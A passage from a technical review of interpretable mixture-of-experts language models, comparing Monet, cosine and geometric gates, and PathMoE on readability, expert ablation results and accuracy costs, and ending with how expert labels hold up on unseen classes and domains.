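Rules over named concepts need a list of concepts, which a language model does not have. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried to make experts readable by using many very small ones, so that each would have room for only one concept. Their language model has 262,144 experts in every layer.

Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet assembles them from halves. Leaving out constants, expert (i, j) computes

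Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ · f(Uᵢ · x)

Here Uᵢ is one of 512 first halves, Vⱼ is one of 512 second halves, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The 512 × 512 combinations give 262,144 experts, but the layer stores only 1,024 halves instead of 524,288. The number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts. An expert's gate weight is the product of the weights of its two halves. If first half 3 has a weight of 0.6 and second half 7 has 0.5, expert (3, 7) has a weight of 0.3. A second version of Monet splits the experts lengthwise and gave better results.

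Building experts from shared halves limits how independent they can be. If the gate selects first halves 3 and 4 and second halves 7 and 8, all four combinations run, so it cannot run experts (3, 7) and (4, 8) in a single selection without also running (3, 8) and (4, 7).

Park and colleagues trained ordinary dense models with the LLaMA design on the same amount of text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on eight benchmarks for the better version of Monet. The five-example prompts include five solved questions.

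| Dense model and Monet, parameters | Dense, no examples | Monet, no examples | Dense, five examples | Monet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million and 850 million | 46.3 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| 1.3 billion and 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| 3.8 billion and 4.1 billion | 52.0 | 51.1 | 56.7 | 55.0 |

The losses are small, between 0.6 and 1.7 points, although Monet had slightly more parameters in each comparison. But an ordinary mixture usually beats a dense model that uses the same computation, and Monet gives up that advantage.

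The evidence that each expert specializes in one concept is mixed. One expert had its highest gate weights on US states and another on chemical formulas. The "Bay" in "Bay Area" and the "Bay" in "Bayesian" went to different experts. But of the ten passages listed for the expert labelled "Bay Areas", seven are about the word "Water", mostly in the names of water authorities.

Removing experts gives a stronger test. The researchers took a version of the model trained on code and removed the experts it used mainly for Python. The share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, while the share for five other programming languages fell by an average of 1.1 points. For each of five languages other than Python, removing that language's own experts lowered the share solved by between 9.1 and 26.6 points.

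School and university subjects were harder to isolate. Removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy on that subject by 2.7 points on average, and by only 0.8 points for law. At this size, Monet answers about 35% of these four-option questions correctly, so its accuracy could fall only about ten points before reaching chance. The dense model lost accuracy across more subjects, but the researchers had removed about 6% of its neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts.

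### Gates that measure similarity

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, made the gate readable and left the experts as ordinary small networks. As in GMoE, the gate scores each expert by cosine similarity, here between the expert's learned vector aᵢ, called its anchor, and the token's hidden state h:

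score = τ · cos(h, aᵢ)

The learned factor τ is about 10, so similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 give scores of about 6 and 5. The first expert then gets about 2.7 times the weight of the second.

Their example is "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews." In the first layer, "film" went almost entirely to an expert whose most typical tokens include "film" and "movie", and "December" went mainly to one for month names. "Positive", "reviews" and "1995" went to experts with no obvious connection to them. "Positive", for example, went mainly to an expert with the typical tokens "is", "Bell" and "Mah", and partly to the expert for month names.

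The researchers contrast this gate with an opaque linear one, but the two are closely related. A linear gate also has one vector per expert, and its score is

wᵢ·h = (length of wᵢ) × (length of h) × cos(wᵢ, h)

Anyone with access to a linear gate can compute the same similarities. With either gate, a similarity of 0.6 to anchor 136 explains a choice only once someone knows what anchor 136 stands for. Ternovtsii and Bilak find this out by listing the tokens that the expert receives.

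Their own comparison supports this view. They trained models with 256 experts per layer that differed only in whether the gate was cosine or linear, and three other language models rated how coherent each expert's typical tokens were. Ratings for the two gates differed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which was not significant. With both gates, 44% to 54% of the experts specialised in syntax (punctuation, word endings and function words), and only 18% to 37% in topics. Perplexity was 12.57 with the cosine gate and 12.45 with the linear one under one training schedule, and 12.52 and 12.57 under another. The cosine gate therefore barely changed perplexity, but it also made the experts no easier to describe.

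In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, the same researchers also simplified the experts. Each expert measures the hidden state along one direction and adds a vector in a second direction. Comparing the second direction with the model's vocabulary shows which words the expert makes more probable. For example, one expert promotes "London", "Paris" and "Berlin", and another promotes "before", "after" and "prior".

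Each token uses four experts per step, so the 14% overlap between the experts for "bank" beside a river and "bank" in finance means that the two shared one expert. The overlap was the same at the second step and rose to 33%, or two shared experts, at the third. These figures come from a single pair of phrases.

Only about 15% of the 8,192 experts had a single clear meaning on inspection, and 65% were moderately polysemantic. The paper calls these experts monosemantic by construction, but a single direction can represent several concepts.

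Interventions on some experts with clear meanings had the expected effects. Moving the gate's input towards the anchor of an expert for time words roughly quadrupled the probability of such words in the median prompt. Rewriting the output vector of an expert for places cut the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change it on others. But blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the gate rarely chose those experts on the test prompts.

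A version with a linear gate supported similar interventions and had a perplexity of 32.76, compared with 33.93 and 34.62 for two versions with the geometric gate. The models had only 76 to 84 million parameters, and all the training text came from Wikipedia.

### One gate for several layers

Ye and colleagues proposed describing the path a token takes through the experts. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) designed PathMoE, a language model with more regular paths. Within each block of four consecutive layers, all layers use the same gate coefficients. A token's hidden state changes gradually from layer to layer, so the gate tends to make similar choices throughout a block, though it can still change them.

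After the researchers matched the expert numbers between layers, a token's top expert stayed the same from one layer to the next 86% of the time, compared with 62% in an ordinary mixture. The sets of experts in neighbouring layers overlapped by about 79%, compared with 48% in the ordinary mixture.

PathMoE also performed better than an ordinary mixture. With 0.9 billion parameters, it had a perplexity of 12.29, compared with 12.91 for the ordinary mixture, and its average accuracy on eight tests was 49.6%, compared with 47.5%. With 16 billion parameters, it averaged 50.3% on twelve tests, and the ordinary mixture averaged 48.4%. However, the larger ordinary mixture was trained without load balancing, and leaving it out had made training less steady at the smaller size, so the second comparison may overstate PathMoE's advantage.

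There are still far too many paths to describe. In 7.2 million tokens, Gu and colleagues counted 5.1 million different paths for PathMoE and 6.3 million for the ordinary mixture. Most paths therefore appeared only once or twice, and a larger sample would presumably contain many more.

Another of their experiments looks more promising for explanation. They trained a PathMoE for 5,000 steps, then allowed only its most frequent paths for the rest of training. Average accuracy with 500 paths was 48.9%, about the same as the 48.7% without the restriction. It was 48.2% with 100 paths and 46.2% with ten. People could check descriptions of 500 paths by hand, but the researchers did not write or test any. To show that paths have meanings, they list common words for selected paths, which include groups such as punctuation, personal names and verbs of speech. They found similar groups in the ordinary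 mixture.

When Gu and colleagues shuffled the experts within every layer, perplexity rose by 237% in PathMoE and by 5,328% in the ordinary mixture. They count the smaller rise as robustness, which would make misrouting less harmful. It may also mean that PathMoE's experts are more alike, in which case knowing which one ran would explain less.

### Does explanation have to cost accuracy?

The designs differ in how much they explain and in what their authors compared them with.

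| Design | What it explains | How researchers tested the explanation | Size | Result against the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IME with a linear gate and soft trees | Gate and experts | People predicted changes in the output | 20 experts | Sales error 79% higher than a neural network's |
| Logic-rule experts | Experts, given the detected concepts | Removing and correcting concepts | 3 to 6 experts | 2 to 5 points below the original network |
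| Monet | Experts, in part | Removing experts | 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters | 0.6 to 1.7 points below dense models |
| Gate with anchors | Gate scores | Language models rated the experts' tokens | 295 million parameters | Perplexity 1.0% higher or 0.4% lower than with a linear gate |
| Geometric gate | Gate scores and the experts' output directions | Blocking, steering and rewriting experts | 76 to 84 million parameters | Perplexity 4% to 6% higher than with a linear gate |
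| PathMoE | Paths, in part | Lists of common words | 0.9 and 16 billion parameters | About 2 points above an ordinary mixture |

Interpretability does not always reduce accuracy. IME's fully interpretable mixtures matched or beat neural networks on many time series and at predicting which customers would leave. The loss in accuracy depends on how close simple formulas come to the best available model, and on the Rossmann sales data they did not come close.

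Nobody has tested the strong form of the claim on language models, because none of these designs makes both the gate and the experts fully readable. Ismail and colleagues left images and text to future work. PathMoE improved accuracy, but it explains little beyond what an ordinary mixture's paths already show.

Several comparisons needed to isolate the loss in performance are also missing. Park and colleagues did not train an ordinary mixture that matched Monet in computation and data. The closest comparison is with OLMoE, which averaged 50.2% after the same number of training tokens, while the Monet of similar active size averaged 47.8%, but OLMoE has five times as many parameters in total. The geometric design's comparison changes only the gate, so it is unknown how much performance is lost by using very simple experts.

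Park and colleagues argue that designing a model to be readable lowers its accuracy less than adding readability later. When they replaced part of the language model Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, its average accuracy fell from 57.1% to 47.3% or lower. This comparison is fair for people who want to control a model through its features, but those who only want to read the model can run the autoencoder alongside it, as Lasy and colleagues did, without changing its accuracy.

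### Labels on unfamiliar inputs

None of these designs has been tested directly on unseen classes. Ghosh and colleagues used CUB and AwA2, but all the classes in their experiments had labelled training images, and their logic experts can output only those classes. A person could in principle add a rule for the okapi, such as "striped legs and brown body", because the rules use named concepts. But the gates would still have no training on okapis, and could send the photograph to an expert without the new rule. ACR handled unseen classes, but its "attribute experts" are not experts in the usual sense.

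There is a little evidence on new domains. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network on one collection of skin images and evaluated it on another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original network's score fell from 0.96 to 0.85 and the complete mixture's from 0.92 to 0.82, so the logic rules gave hardly any protection. A follow-up, *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023), assumes that the readable part of a network stays roughly valid in a new domain. But its method retrains the concept detectors and fine-tunes the experts on chest X-rays from the new domain, so the domain is no longer unseen when the experts are used.

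Ternovtsii and Bilak repeated their comparison on general web text using newly trained models. This shows that similar specialisation can develop again, but it does not test whether existing labels stay correct. They accept that anchors may not transfer to another domain without further training.

A readable expert can also give an exact explanation of a wrong answer. If a detector mistakes the shading in a pencil sketch for stripes, the rule "striped, therefore zebra" accurately describes how the model reached its answer, even though the animal may be a horse. A direct test would label the experts using photographs, keep those labels fixed, and then use sketches to measure how well the labels predict the gate's choices and the effects of removing experts.
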